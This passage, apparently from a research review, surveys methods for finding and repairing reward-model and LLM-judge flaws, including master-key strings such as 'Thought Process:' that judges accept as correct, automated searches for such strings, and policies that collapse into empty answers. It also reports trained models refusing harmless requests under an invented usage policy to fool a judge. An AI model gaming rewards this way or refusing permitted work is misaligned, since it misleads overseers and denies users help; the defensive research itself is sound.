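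With human data, policies trained on the repaired reward kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary reward model. In the set-up with a known gold reward, adversarial training raised the highest score a policy reached only slightly. The main gain came later in training, when policies trained on an ordinary reward model had begun to get worse and those trained on the repaired one had not. Adversarial training therefore mostly gave developers more room for error in deciding when to stop training.

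The evidence for longer stable training comes from automated scoring by DeepSeek-R1, Llama 405B and the 70B reward model. Two of the three had performed poorly on text with gibberish in the middle, and no human raters took part. A policy that had learned to exploit a weakness shared by the scorers would have scored just as well.

Accuracy on ordinary comparisons barely changed. The repaired reward model scored 84.0% on RewardBench, compared with 83.3% for the ordinary one. The repaired model scored about three points higher on the benchmark's difficult chat questions and about one point lower on the easy ones.

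To check whether any unusual bad answers could provide much of the benefit, the team also tried RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers taken at random from other prompts. RRM did well, but policy training was much more stable with Adv-RM.

Policies did best when the reward model had trained on about 1,000 attack pairs, and did worse when it had trained on more. The researchers suspect that the samples are too alike. An adversary that has discovered the missing-punctuation flaw can produce thousands of answers without punctuation, but after the first few hundred, further examples teach the reward model little except to give punctuation too much weight. Continuing past two rounds of retraining brought minimal gains.

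Two adversarial rounds tripled the GPU time, from 224 hours to 672. Training an ordinary reward model took 32 hours, and then training a policy took 192. Each adversarial round added 192 hours for the adversary and 32 for a new reward model.

### Flaws that both reward models share

The search depends on the second model correctly scoring answers that the target overrates. If both overrate an answer, the adversary gets a low reward for it. In the example above, a bad answer that both models score at 2 earns −18, less than an unremarkable answer that both score just above 0. Training therefore steers the adversary away from flaws that the two models share, and the filter would discard any it found. Bukharin and colleagues name this as a limitation and call for better ways of detecting out-of-distribution answers.

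Two reward models are likely to share flaws when they learn from the same comparisons. In the set-up with a known gold reward, the two models differed only in the order of their training data. If annotators slightly favoured jargon or long lists, both models would have learned to favour them. Disagreement between the models is better at revealing errors on inputs where the data didn't settle the right score than errors the models learned from the data. A second model built by different people from different data should share fewer flaws, but it may still share some because annotators have similar habits.

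After Adv-RM's adversary has run out of successful attacks, a different search may still find some. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) search text that this adversary would be unlikely to produce, because it writes natural language. They scramble an attacking model's vocabulary so that whatever it writes reaches the reward model as nonsense. They tested this on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. It gave the nonsense an average score of 43.8, compared with 17.5 for reference answers from GPT-5. All 800 nonsense answers scored higher than the reference answer to the same prompt.

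Random strings of tokens averaged −3.4, so the high scores came from the search and not from strangeness alone. Scrambling ensures that the answer is bad, so Zhang and colleagues only had to raise the target's score and needed no second reward model. This meant they could find flaws that every reward model shares. But the method covers only gibberish and does not test whether the target also overrates readable bad answers.

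### Steering an answer word by word

REFORM, the method in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), also works without a second reward model. It looks for good answers that the reward model scores too low and bad answers that it scores too high. To find them, it uses the reward model's own scores to steer another language model as that model writes, rather than training an adversary.

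To find an underrated good answer, the method starts with a policy trained to give answers of the preferred kind. At each step the policy proposes its five most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). The method adds each of them to the text so far, has the reward model score the result, and picks the token with the lowest value of

reward of the text so far − α × log(probability of the token)

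The second term, weighted by α, favours likely tokens and keeps the text readable. Each choice moves the answer towards a low score while keeping it close to what a well-behaved policy would write. To find bad answers that the reward model overrates, the researchers train a policy on the same preference data with the labels swapped, so that it learns to give the rejected kind of answer, and then pick the tokens that raise the reward. The reward model learned from complete answers, so scoring unfinished text is only an approximation, but scoring every possible continuation would take far too long.

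Some of the results look odd. One prompt was a question about what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The reward model gave 3.2 to the preferred answer, glitter or confetti, and 0.7 to the rejected answer, cat litter and crushed vitamins that might cause an allergic reaction. REFORM produced a rambling refusal full of misspellings, which scored −3.6. In another case, a badly misspelled answer on stealing personal data scored 6.0, while the answer people preferred scored 3.4.

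The researchers run this search only on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. They choose these pairs because earlier work suggested that they influence training most. They keep a new answer only if it reverses the ranking, meaning that a good answer scores below the original rejected answer or a bad one scores above the original preferred answer. They then add the corrected pairs to the original data and train a new reward model on the combined set.

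The reward model had to be retrained from scratch to keep most of its accuracy. On BeaverTails, a set of about 75,000 safety preference pairs, the original model ranked 68.8% of test pairs correctly, and the retrained one 67.0%. When the researchers instead continued training the original model on the attack pairs alone, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, close to chance. Adding a term that kept the model's internal representations close to their old values raised this only to 52.3%. On the second data set, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless comparisons, full retraining reduced accuracy even less, from 63.3% to 62.7%.

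### What REFORM's robustness figures measure

To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had a language model alter good answers in four ways. It made them wordier, put harmful words in capitals, repeated harmful words or misspelled them. They then measured how much less often the reward model ranked the good answer above the bad one. In the version published in July 2026, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) reports that REFORM improved robustness by 35% to 45% on average for reward models built from Mistral 7B and the larger Qwen 2.5 14B. The retrained models did slightly worse than the originals when harmful words were in capitals.

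The search finds different flaws in different reward models. Pathmanathan and Huang noticed that it exploited a weakness for mixed languages in the Qwen reward model that it had not found in the Mistral one. A list of suspected flaws drawn up in advance could easily have missed this weakness.

All four tests alter good answers, however, and the search is weaker on bad ones. Among good answers, it found reversals far more reliably than random changes or a language model given a list of features to vary, but among bad answers it did no better than either method. The cause was the limit of five candidate tokens. With ten or more, the search found more overrated bad answers, but they became harder to read, and the researchers did not want to train on meaningless text.

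This is the more serious gap for reward hacking. Training moves a policy towards whatever scores high, so the policy will eventually find an overrated bad answer if one is within reach. An underrated good answer does less harm, because the policy avoids it and usually has other good answers to give. REFORM's robustness figures are therefore better evidence of how fairly the reward model scores clumsy good answers than of how well it resists reward hacking.

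Training a reward model to accept misspelled refusals could also produce policies that misspell. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that the drift penalty prevents this by keeping a policy close to its starting model, which writes clean text, and that training gives the policy no incentive to change. Their results support this. Policies trained on the new reward were about as readable and varied as those trained on the old one, and the language model Gemini rated their answers as slightly less harmful. The argument holds only while the penalty is strong enough, because the new reward model penalizes bad spelling less.

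### Training on small edits to existing answers

The third project edits existing answers instead of writing new ones. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, from the University of Waterloo, groups reward models with the retrievers and rerankers that search engines use to find and order passages, since all of them score text. The researchers define failure for all of these models as a ranking error, in which a text that should lose scores higher than one that should win.

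They attacked each reward model with four kinds of change.

- Character and word edits insert, delete, swap or duplicate letters and words.
- Gradient-guided swaps use the reward model's internal calculations to find the replacement tokens that should raise the score most.
- Plausible swaps take their replacements from a language model that fills in blanks, so the text stays fairly readable.
- Sentence insertion adds an unrelated sentence.

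In the three editing attacks, a program starts with a rejected answer and tries to make it outscore the preferred one. It tests 256 variants at each step, keeps the best 16 and continues for up to 512 steps. The insertion attack adds its sentence to a preferred answer and succeeds if the score rises at all. For example, one refusal of a harmful request scored higher when it opened with a line saying that the model had been jailbroken.

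The training methods mirror the attacks. For each answer in the data, the researchers make an altered copy with a single edit or insertion and add a penalty to the loss:

penalty = w × max(0, score of the altered copy − score of the original)²

The penalty is zero unless the alteration raises the score, and w sets its strength. Another method, taken directly from image classification, shifts the numbers that represent each token by a small calculated amount and trains on the result. The researchers also tried training the reward model to give paraphrases the same score. Their combined method uses everything except paraphrases and plausible swaps.

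The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against a 3-billion-parameter reward model, with each kind of training at medium strength.

| Training | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93% | 95% | 99% | 2.3% |
| Character and word edits | 67% | 88% | 96% | 1.8% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 74% | 68% | 97% | 2.0% |
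| Shifted token representations | 89% | 93% | 98% | 2.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 85% | 92% | 98% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 93% | 94% | 99% | 2.2% |
| Combined | 63% | 65% | 97% | 0.03% |

Each method worked best against the attack it imitated. Training on either of the two cruder kinds of edit also protected well against the other, but training on edits hardly helped against inserted sentences. For rerankers, training on inserted sentences made some editing attacks easier. Combining the methods gave the best or joint best result against three of the four attacks on reward models, with slightly lower average benchmark accuracy (62.9% instead of 63.3%).

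The success rates remain high because a single attack can test more than 130,000 variants. The researchers show that the same models look much safer when the attack has a smaller budget. The number of edits needed is more informative than the success rate. Character and word edits took 98 steps on average against the ordinary reward model and 276 against the combined one. For plausible swaps, the average rose only from 49 to 83, so the combined training gave the least protection against the attack whose results read most like normal text.

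Paraphrase training did little here, but in *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found that it protected reward models against other kinds of rewording as well as paraphrases, and roughly halved the loss of accuracy on one difficult set of questions. The two findings are compatible because Wu and colleagues tested transformations that people had defined in advance, and training that handles those may still fail against the Waterloo attacks, which try thousands of others until one works.

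Larger reward models and more data did not solve the problem either. The Waterloo researchers attacked three versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on 26 million preference pairs. The 3-billion-parameter version generally resisted the attacks better than the 1-billion and 8-billion versions, and inserting sentences worked more often on larger models.

### What changed for the policies

A reward model that resists scrambled letters may still fail against a policy, which writes fluent text and can raise the score in other ways. The Waterloo team therefore trained policies with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on both ordinary and combined reward models. Policies trained on the combined models drifted less from their starting point. For the larger policies, the team also had Gemini 3 Flash compare answers to about 1,770 prompts, showing each pair in both orders.

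The judge slightly preferred the policies trained on the hardened reward. With the weaker drift penalty, these policies won about 46% of comparisons, lost about 43%, and tied the rest. With a penalty twice as strong, they won 46% and lost between 39% and 40%. The differences were statistically significant. Stronger adversarial training made no clear difference to the policies.

The researchers interpret the smaller drift as a sign of less reward hacking. This is plausible, since a policy that finds fewer loopholes gets less reward for moving away from normal writing. But a policy may also drift less because its reward encourages all changes less strongly, including improvements. The judge's preference makes this second explanation less likely, although the team did not ask people to compare the answers.

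### Where the labels come from

All three methods need a label for which answer in a pair is better, and none of them gets it from a person during training. Adv-RM treats an answer as bad if the second reward model scores it very low. REFORM treats answers from the well-behaved policy as good and answers from the policy with swapped labels as bad. The Waterloo method treats the original text as better, on the assumption that a random edit or an unrelated sentence cannot improve it.

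These assumptions are compatible, even though they can give the same answer different labels, because each label belongs to a different comparison. Adv-RM would probably label a misspelled refusal to a harmful request as rejected, because it compares the refusal with an ordinary answer, which would often be a clean refusal. REFORM would label the misspelled refusal as preferred, because it compares it with harmful advice. The Waterloo penalty compares it with its own text before the edits. All three labels fit one sensible ranking, in which a clean refusal comes first, a misspelled one second and harmful advice last. It would be a mistake to ignore the comparisons and teach the reward model that misspelled refusals are simply good or simply bad.

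Only Adv-RM's assumption has been tested directly against human judgement. For two of the three large reward models, annotators confirmed about four in five attacks. Some of the rest may have been as good as the ordinary answers, and training on them as rejected answers would teach the reward model a new error. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini to rate whether REFORM's answers were still as harmful or harmless as the originals, but trained on them without a human check. They suggest that people could label the answers in a further round.

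REFORM also inherits any flaws in the preference data. The data record only which of two answers people liked better, so a preferred answer can still be bad. In the example about stolen personal data, the preferred answer also gave illegal advice. A policy trained on such pairs sometimes behaves badly, but REFORM still labels the policy's answers as good.

The Waterloo assumption is safest for a single scrambled word and weakens as edits accumulate. In one attack, the rejected answer was a guide to building a generator of racial slurs. After 195 plausible swaps it outscored the refusal, but its closing steps now included a warning that producing racist content is illegal. The edited answer was still worse than a refusal, but the swaps had changed its content, and enough of them could turn a bad answer into a decent one. Some of the 97% success rate may therefore reflect real improvements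 in the text. This affects the measurement more than the training, which used single edits and no plausible swaps.

All three methods could miss a fluent answer that contains a false claim. If two reward models both lack the relevant fact, they will score the answer high, so Adv-RM's adversary isn't rewarded for writing it. REFORM's well-behaved policy may have learned the false claim and repeat it in an answer that is treated as good. The Waterloo penalty only compares the answer with altered copies of itself, so it can miss an error that was already in the original. To label that answer correctly, developers need a person who knows the subject or a program that can check the claim.

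## Repairing automated judges and attacking them again

Attack samples are easy to label when the question has a known answer. For example, developers don't need an expert or a second reward model to tell that a response consisting only of a colon does not solve a mathematics problem. They often use a judge even for such questions, because a program can fail to recognise a correct answer in an unusual format. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that rule-based checkers rejected about 14% of correct mathematical answers. A judge is more flexible, but it may accept responses that contain no answer.

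### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across this flaw when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, on 30,000 questions, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge received the question, the smaller model's response and a reference answer, and its YES or NO became a reward of 1 or 0. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 further questions, 94% of the trained model's responses contained only "Thought Process:", and nearly all the others were similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

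The team then chose ten strings of this kind, which they call master keys. Four are symbols: a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six are openers, including "Solution" in four languages. They submitted each string as the whole response to about 18,000 questions from five test sets. None of the strings contains an answer, so every YES from a judge is a false positive.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Worst rate for one string on one test set |
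|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-32B (repaired) | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM-7B (repaired) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

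Results varied widely around these averages. General-Verifier, which its developers had trained specifically to grade answers, rejected most of the strings nearly every time, but it accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters graded well and had fairly low false positive rates, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. When the team removed the question from the prompt, the 72B judge's average false positive rate fell from 88% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. It fell only from 62% to 50% on open-ended questions, and judges often need to see those questions to tell whether two answers mean the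 same thing.

Having the judge reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts cut the 72B judge's rate from 51% to 5% on one general test set, but raised the 7B judge's rate on GSM8K from 13% to 88%.

### Training on truncated answers

To repair the judges, Zhao and colleagues started with a published set of 160,000 graded responses. They drew 20,000 questions from it, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. This sentence typically states only what the solution has to find. The team labelled all 20,000 sentences NO, added them to the original data and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined set. They excluded the ten master keys from the new samples. The resulting judges, Master-RM-7B and Master-RM-32B, almost never accepted a master key.

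Ordinary grading data accounts for much of this improvement. Multi-sub RM was trained from the same 7B model on the same 160,000 examples, but without the truncated answers. Its average false positive rate was 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the 7B model before training. Adding the truncated answers removed most of the remaining false positives, chiefly on open-ended questions, where the average rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

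Adding thousands of examples all labeled NO could make a judge too strict, so the team also checked the repaired model, Master-RM-7B, on ordinary grading. The repair did not visibly make its grading worse. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree. On 500 responses that the researchers had graded by hand, Master-RM-7B scored 0.90 and Multi-sub RM 0.91. On VerifyBench, a public test of judges, Master-RM-7B was right 94.5% of the time and Multi-sub RM 95.0%. On the harder version of that test, Master-RM-7B scored 84.4% and Multi-sub RM 82.5%.

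However, grading ordinary answers well does not show that a judge resists attack. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in the collapsed run, agreed with the human graders almost as well as the repaired model did (0.88). Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge to grade mathematics more accurately. Policies then hacked the fine-tuned judge during reinforcement learning, although they had not hacked the less accurate original.

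### A search through likely words

Ten strings are a narrow test, and Zhao and colleagues had chosen them by hand. When they searched for sentences similar in meaning to their master keys, they had already found another, "Let's do this step by step.", that fooled GPT-4o on half of GSM8K.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025) automated the search in *AdvJudge-Zero* (last revised October 2026). Their method needs no starting list and relies on the probabilities that a language model assigns to the next token.

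1. The program gives the model a grading prompt that breaks off where the response should begin, and keeps the 300 most likely first tokens.
2. It extends these to longer strings and keeps fewer at each length: 200 strings of two tokens, 100 of three, and so on down to five strings of seven tokens.
3. It inserts each string as the whole response to 50 questions and computes the model's score for "No" minus its score for "Yes". If the result is negative, the judge accepts the string.
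4. It ranks the strings by how many verdicts they flip and how far they shift this difference.

A search takes 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor for each combination of model and test set. Unlike the gibberish that can fool reward models, the strings are text that a language model is likely to produce, so a policy might well write them during training. One of the strings, "Okay,", on its own made the judge Qwen3-30B accept between 50% and 87% of the cases in each of four test sets.

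Li and colleagues ran the search on six general-purpose models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each on four test sets. They counted a question as a failure if at least one string made the judge output YES. The strings they found caused failures on more than 90% of questions in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and test set. The ten master keys produced average failure rates of 54% to 72%.

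The comparison favours the search, because hundreds of strings have more chances to succeed than ten. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, the best string succeeded on 33% of questions, the best ten on 62%, the best 70 on 71% and all 936 together on 99.9%. The best ten strings from the search did about as well as the hand-picked ones typically do. The gain came from hundreds of weaker strings that worked on the remaining questions.

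The repaired judge, Master-RM, did worse on this wider test. It had accepted the ten master keys in about 0% of cases, but the new strings succeeded on 2.3% to 9.6% of questions, depending on the test set. These strings came from general-purpose models, and the search had not targeted Master-RM, so a search that did might find more.

Li and colleagues also tested Multi-sub RM, and comparing it with Master-RM-7B shows how much the 20,000 truncated answers helped against new attacks. Strings from Qwen models succeeded on 4.8% of questions with Multi-sub RM and 3.8% with Master-RM-7B. For strings from Llama and Gemma models, the rates were 1.5% and 1.0%. With 1,200 questions, differences this small could be due to chance.

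### Sampling at random and sampling by type

Li and colleagues next used the attack strings to repair three judges. For each judge they built 10,000 training examples, half labelled correct and half incorrect. The correct half contained reference answers with casual lead-ins such as "So we get". The incorrect half was split evenly among bare attack strings, ordinary wrong answers, and attack strings inside a plausible sentence. They included the last two types so that a judge would not learn merely to reject odd-looking text.

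The training strings came only from models in the judge's own family. For Omni-Judge, which is built on Llama, the team trained on strings found with Llama models and tested on strings found with Qwen and Gemma models. The test therefore measures whether the repair also works against attacks found with other model families.

The researchers compared two ways of choosing strings. The first draws at random from the whole pool. The second sorts the pool into nine types by how the strings work, picks a type at random and then picks a string of that type. For example, one type imitates the hidden markers that open a chat assistant's turn, and another plants a second "Reference Answer" heading inside the response. In Omni-Judge's pool of 265 strings, the two most common types had 130 and 100 strings, and the five rarest had two each. Drawing by type raises each of those rare types' share of the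 attack examples from less than 1% to 11%.

| Judge | Training | Failures on strings from its own family | Failures on strings from other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | None | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| Omni-Judge | Random strings | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| Omni-Judge | Nine types equally | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | Random strings | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | Nine types equally | 3.8% | 0.6% |
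| Multi-sub RM | None | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| Multi-sub RM | Random strings | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Multi-sub RM | Nine types equally | 2.9% | 0.6% |

Training on random strings gave Omni-Judge a perfect score against familiar attacks but left its average failure rate against unfamiliar ones unchanged. Failures on GSM8K fell from 62% to 40%, but failures on a set of questions from many subjects rose from 34% to 72%. Nearly all the failures on that set came from strings with a planted "Reference Answer" heading, and the training pool contained only two such strings. Training equally on all nine types of string reduced that set's failure rate to 17%.

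The two recipes did equally well on Qwen3-30B and Multi-sub RM. No single type made up 30% of the strings in the Qwen pools, so random drawing already covered the rarer types. Sorting by type therefore helps when one kind of attack dominates the pool and does little harm when none does. All the retrained judges still accepted at least 99.9% of correct answers.

### More types or more strings

A further experiment on Omni-Judge varied the number of strings and kept the training method the same.

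| Attack strings in the training data | Failures on strings from other families |
|---|---|
| None | 30.4% |
| 5, from five types | 1.3% |
| 10, covering all nine types | 4.0% |
| 20, spread over the types | 12.5% |
| 50, of which 41 come from two types | 99.9% |
| The 10 that flipped the most verdicts | 98.2% |
| The 10 hand-picked master keys | 15.0% |
| All 265, nine types equally | 10.0% |

The judge repaired with five strings had the lowest failure rate, but it also rejected one in six correct answers. Ten strings covering all nine types worked better than the full pool, and the judge repaired with them accepted every correct answer. Using the ten most successful strings instead made the judge far worse than it was before the repair. Li and colleagues conclude that the variety of mechanisms matters more than the number or strength of the samples.

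Comparing two sets of ten strings from the same pool supports this well. The collapse at 50 strings is harder to explain. The researchers attribute it to two types dominating the set, but two types also make up 87% of the full pool, and drawing randomly from that pool gave 32% rather than 99.9%. Each row comes from a single training run, so chance may explain part of the collapse. In a repeat of the experiment on Multi-sub RM, failures stayed between 0.5% and 1% with either 5 or 50 strings.

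Defining the types took human judgement, including reading about 100 strings and writing rules for sorting them. Two language models given only short definitions of the types sorted the strings almost identically, so the categories are not arbitrary. But when clustering algorithms grouped the strings instead, by the questions they worked on or by their wording, the retrained judges failed on 97% and 99.6% of questions.

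Cleaning responses before they reach the judge does not always work, though it would be a simpler remedy. For Qwen3-30B, the failure rate stayed at 96% to 97% after special markers were removed from the attack strings. Ordinary words also cause that judge to fail, and no filter can remove them without damaging real answers.

### Searching the retrained judges

Li and colleagues attacked the three retrained judges again in two ways. They first sampled new strings from the words each judge was likely to produce. This attack succeeded in none of 50 attempts against Omni-Judge, none of 807 against Qwen3-30B, and 18 of 685 against Multi-sub RM. Most of those 18 strings planted a false reference answer. The attack is weak against Omni-Judge, though, because a specialised judge made to continue the prompt tends to write plausible answers, some of which are correct.

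They then ran the original search on two general-purpose models with the questions in a different random order and found 3,954 strings that the first search had missed. The Omni-Judge trained on nine types failed on 12% of questions, and the one trained on random strings failed on 31%, much as before. But Qwen3-30B's failure rate rose from 0.4% in the earlier test to 10%, and Multi-sub RM's rose from 0.5% to 9%. The new set contained about nine times as many strings as the earlier test for these two judges, so each question had more chances to fail. Their near-zero failure rates had depended on how many strings the testers tried, as Master-RM's had.

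### Replacing the answer and adding to it

In all these tests the attack string was the entire response, but a policy in training is more likely to write a wrong solution with a suspicious phrase somewhere in it. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they added one attack string to the end of a wrong answer written as a plausible sentence, such as "Therefore, 17." A third kind of test trains a policy on the judge's rewards to see whether it discovers a flaw.

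| Judge, before any retraining by Li and colleagues | String replaces the answer | String follows a wrong answer | Policy trained on the judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 99% | 58% | No collapse |
| Qwen3-30B | 99% | 23% | Collapse in 5 of 10 runs on MATH |
| General-Verifier | Under 4% | Not tested | Collapse in 5 of 5 runs |
| Master-RM-7B | 2% to 10% | 0% | Not tested |

Adding a string to a wrong answer is much less effective at fooling the judges than replacing the answer with the string. Master-RM made no mistakes on 200 wrong answers with an added string, so its remaining failures involve responses with no content. Without an added string, the judges accepted at most 2% of the wrong answers.

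The results of the first two tests did not predict the third. Omni-Judge looked at least as weak as Qwen3-30B in both, but the policy never wrote the strings that fool Omni-Judge. General-Verifier looked strong because the search had covered attacks that do not work on it. When the researchers tried ten strings that planted a false reference answer, at least one fooled General-Verifier on 32% of MATH problems.

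### Reinforcement learning with a repaired judge

The main training experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, as the policy and Qwen3-30B as the judge. Li and colleagues trained the policy on 500 MATH problems, in ten runs with the original judge and ten with the retrained one. Each run produced 8,000 responses. They called a run collapsed if the judge accepted 200 or more wrong responses.

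Five of 10 runs collapsed with the original judge, and none did with the retrained judge. The average number of wrongly accepted responses fell from 655 to 42. On GSM8K, collapses fell from 3 of 10 runs to none, and the average number of wrongly accepted responses fell from 665 to 27. A single run with 5,629 wrongly accepted responses inflated the 665 average. The median fell from 86 to 17.

Empty responses, a simpler trick than any in the pool, accounted for 88% of the policy's false positives with the original judge. Retraining the judge reduced false positives of this kind from 11,594 to 74 across both test sets, although empty responses were not one of the attack types. So the repair did carry over to a related flaw that the policy found by itself.

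The team had retrained the judge on random strings, so this experiment does not test the value of covering nine types. They tried to test that with Omni-Judge, but even the policy trained on the original Omni-Judge did not collapse, so they had nothing to compare.

Retraining the judge also did not prevent every kind of breakdown. Li and colleagues write in their abstract that it eliminated both the surges in false positives and the collapse of responses to almost nothing. But in 2 of the 10 MATH runs with the retrained judge, and in one on GSM8K, responses still ended up averaging fewer than 30 words. False positives stayed low in these runs, so the cause was something in the training other than the judge rewarding shorter answers.

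### Where policies still found flaws

A larger, 7B policy still hacked the original Qwen3-30B judge, but less often. Three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the 200 that counted as a collapse. The team did not train the 7B policy with the retrained judge, so the protection from retraining is untested at that size.

The five runs with General-Verifier failed differently. This judge writes out its reasoning before it decides, and when the policy's solution broke off before reaching an answer, the judge supplied one in its own reasoning and then approved the solution. About half of the 8,000 responses in each run were false positives. Training a judge to reject particular strings does not address this, because the fault is in how the judge handles a missing answer.

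*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports more elaborate attacks on open-ended tasks, which have no reference answer. The trained models learned a strategy that resembles nothing in a collection of short strings. They refused a harmless request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and added an assessment that praised the refusal. This fooled the judge used as the gold standard, even though its prompt included a rule against such manipulation. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training.

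### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Omni-Judge survived training because a flaw matters only if the policy happens to produce responses that exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) uses this observation to predict which flaws a policy will exploit first. It multiplies the share of responses in which the starting policy writes a given string by the share of cases in which the judge accepts that string. With 256 responses per training step, a string that the policy writes 3% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 4.6 rewards per step. A string with rates of 1% and 90% earns about 2.3. The first string should take over sooner, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

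The researchers tested 14 kinds of string on seven judges. Their policy almost never wrote such strings unprompted, so they first fine-tuned it to write each one at a chosen rate. The policy began to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The string with the highest product came first in all 12, while the string the judge accepted most often came first in only 6.

Exploitation appeared only on hard questions. The training method compares eight responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On an easy question, most honest responses already earn the reward, so a trick gains little. On a hard question, the response that uses the trick may be the only one rewarded, and Lyu and colleagues calculate that it is then reinforced about 2.6 times as strongly. This may be why the 7B policy, which could solve more problems, hacked less than the 0.5B policy.

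Some judges from 2026 still have these flaws. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a single opening brace as the answer to 85% of problems and rejected almost everything else on the list. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and almost nothing else.

Lyu and colleagues also simulated a patch by adding a rule that rejected one kind of string. In two runs, they blocked the string that the policy had exploited first. The policy switched to another, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later. In two other runs, they blocked the string that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same string as it had without the patch.

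Blocking known tricks one at a time therefore has to continue until the search finds no new ones, and Li and colleagues did not retrain their judges on the strings from the second search. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) ran the full cycle in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, on programs that check the work of AI agents. One model tries to pass the check without doing the task, a second patches the check, and a third confirms that honest solutions still pass. On KernelBench, a set of programming tasks, the success rate of publicly reported exploits fell from 62% to zero. The attacker in the loop can be weaker than the models the patched check has to stop. A loop run with Gemini 3 Flash cut the attack success rate of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro from 76% to zero on KernelBench, and from 39% to 17% on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, another benchmark for agents.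 A follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), reports that loops run with weaker models such as GPT-5.6-Luna also reduced the attack success of stronger agents.

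## Changing how the reward is computed

Developers can also leave a flawed reward model in place and change how training uses its score. One method multiplies the score by a second model's estimate of whether the answer deserves it. Others penalise the part of the score that seems undeserved, or change the last step of the reward calculation. All of these methods still need attack samples to show which high scores are wrong.

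### A Hacker and an Auditor

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two models against each other while the reward model stays fixed. The Hacker is a language model that writes answers. The Auditor is a small classifier that estimates the probability that an answer got its score without exploiting flaws in the reward model.

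The Auditor takes as input the reward model's activations just before the final score, rather than the answer itself. These activations are 4,096 numbers, which the reward model then reduces to one. Two answers with the same score can have very different activations, so the Auditor can use information that the score doesn't contain.

Reinforcement learning trains the Hacker to maximise

proxy reward + 0.5 × log(Auditor's confidence) − 0.1 × (drift from the starting model)

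The logarithm is zero when the Auditor's confidence that an answer is honest is 1, and it falls steeply as that confidence approaches zero. A confidence of 0.9 lowers the Hacker's reward by 0.05, while a confidence of 0.1 lowers it by 1.15. The Hacker therefore gets the most reward from answers that score high and also receive high confidence from the Auditor. The drift penalty keeps the Hacker's text plausible.

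The Auditor learns from labelled examples of both kinds. Its honest examples are preferred answers from human preference data, which the team checked against a measure suited to each task. Its dishonest examples come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good. To filter these out, the team computes

suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C compares the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred answer with the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's, both in activation space. It equals 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

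Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's answer 3, so G is 1. If C is 0.9, the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in much the same way as the preferred answer does, and the suspicion is 0.1. If C is 0.2, the Hacker has raised the score in some other way, and the suspicion is 0.8.

The two models have to improve at a similar pace. If the Auditor learns too fast, the Hacker gets no useful signal, and if the Auditor learns too slowly, it misses new tricks. For the first 200 steps, the team updates the Auditor once for every five Hacker updates. After that, the Auditor learns only while its average confidence in the Hacker's recent answers is above 0.5, which means the Hacker is fooling it. The team also stores up to 1,000 old attacks that still fool the Auditor and mixes them into its training so it does not forget earlier tricks.

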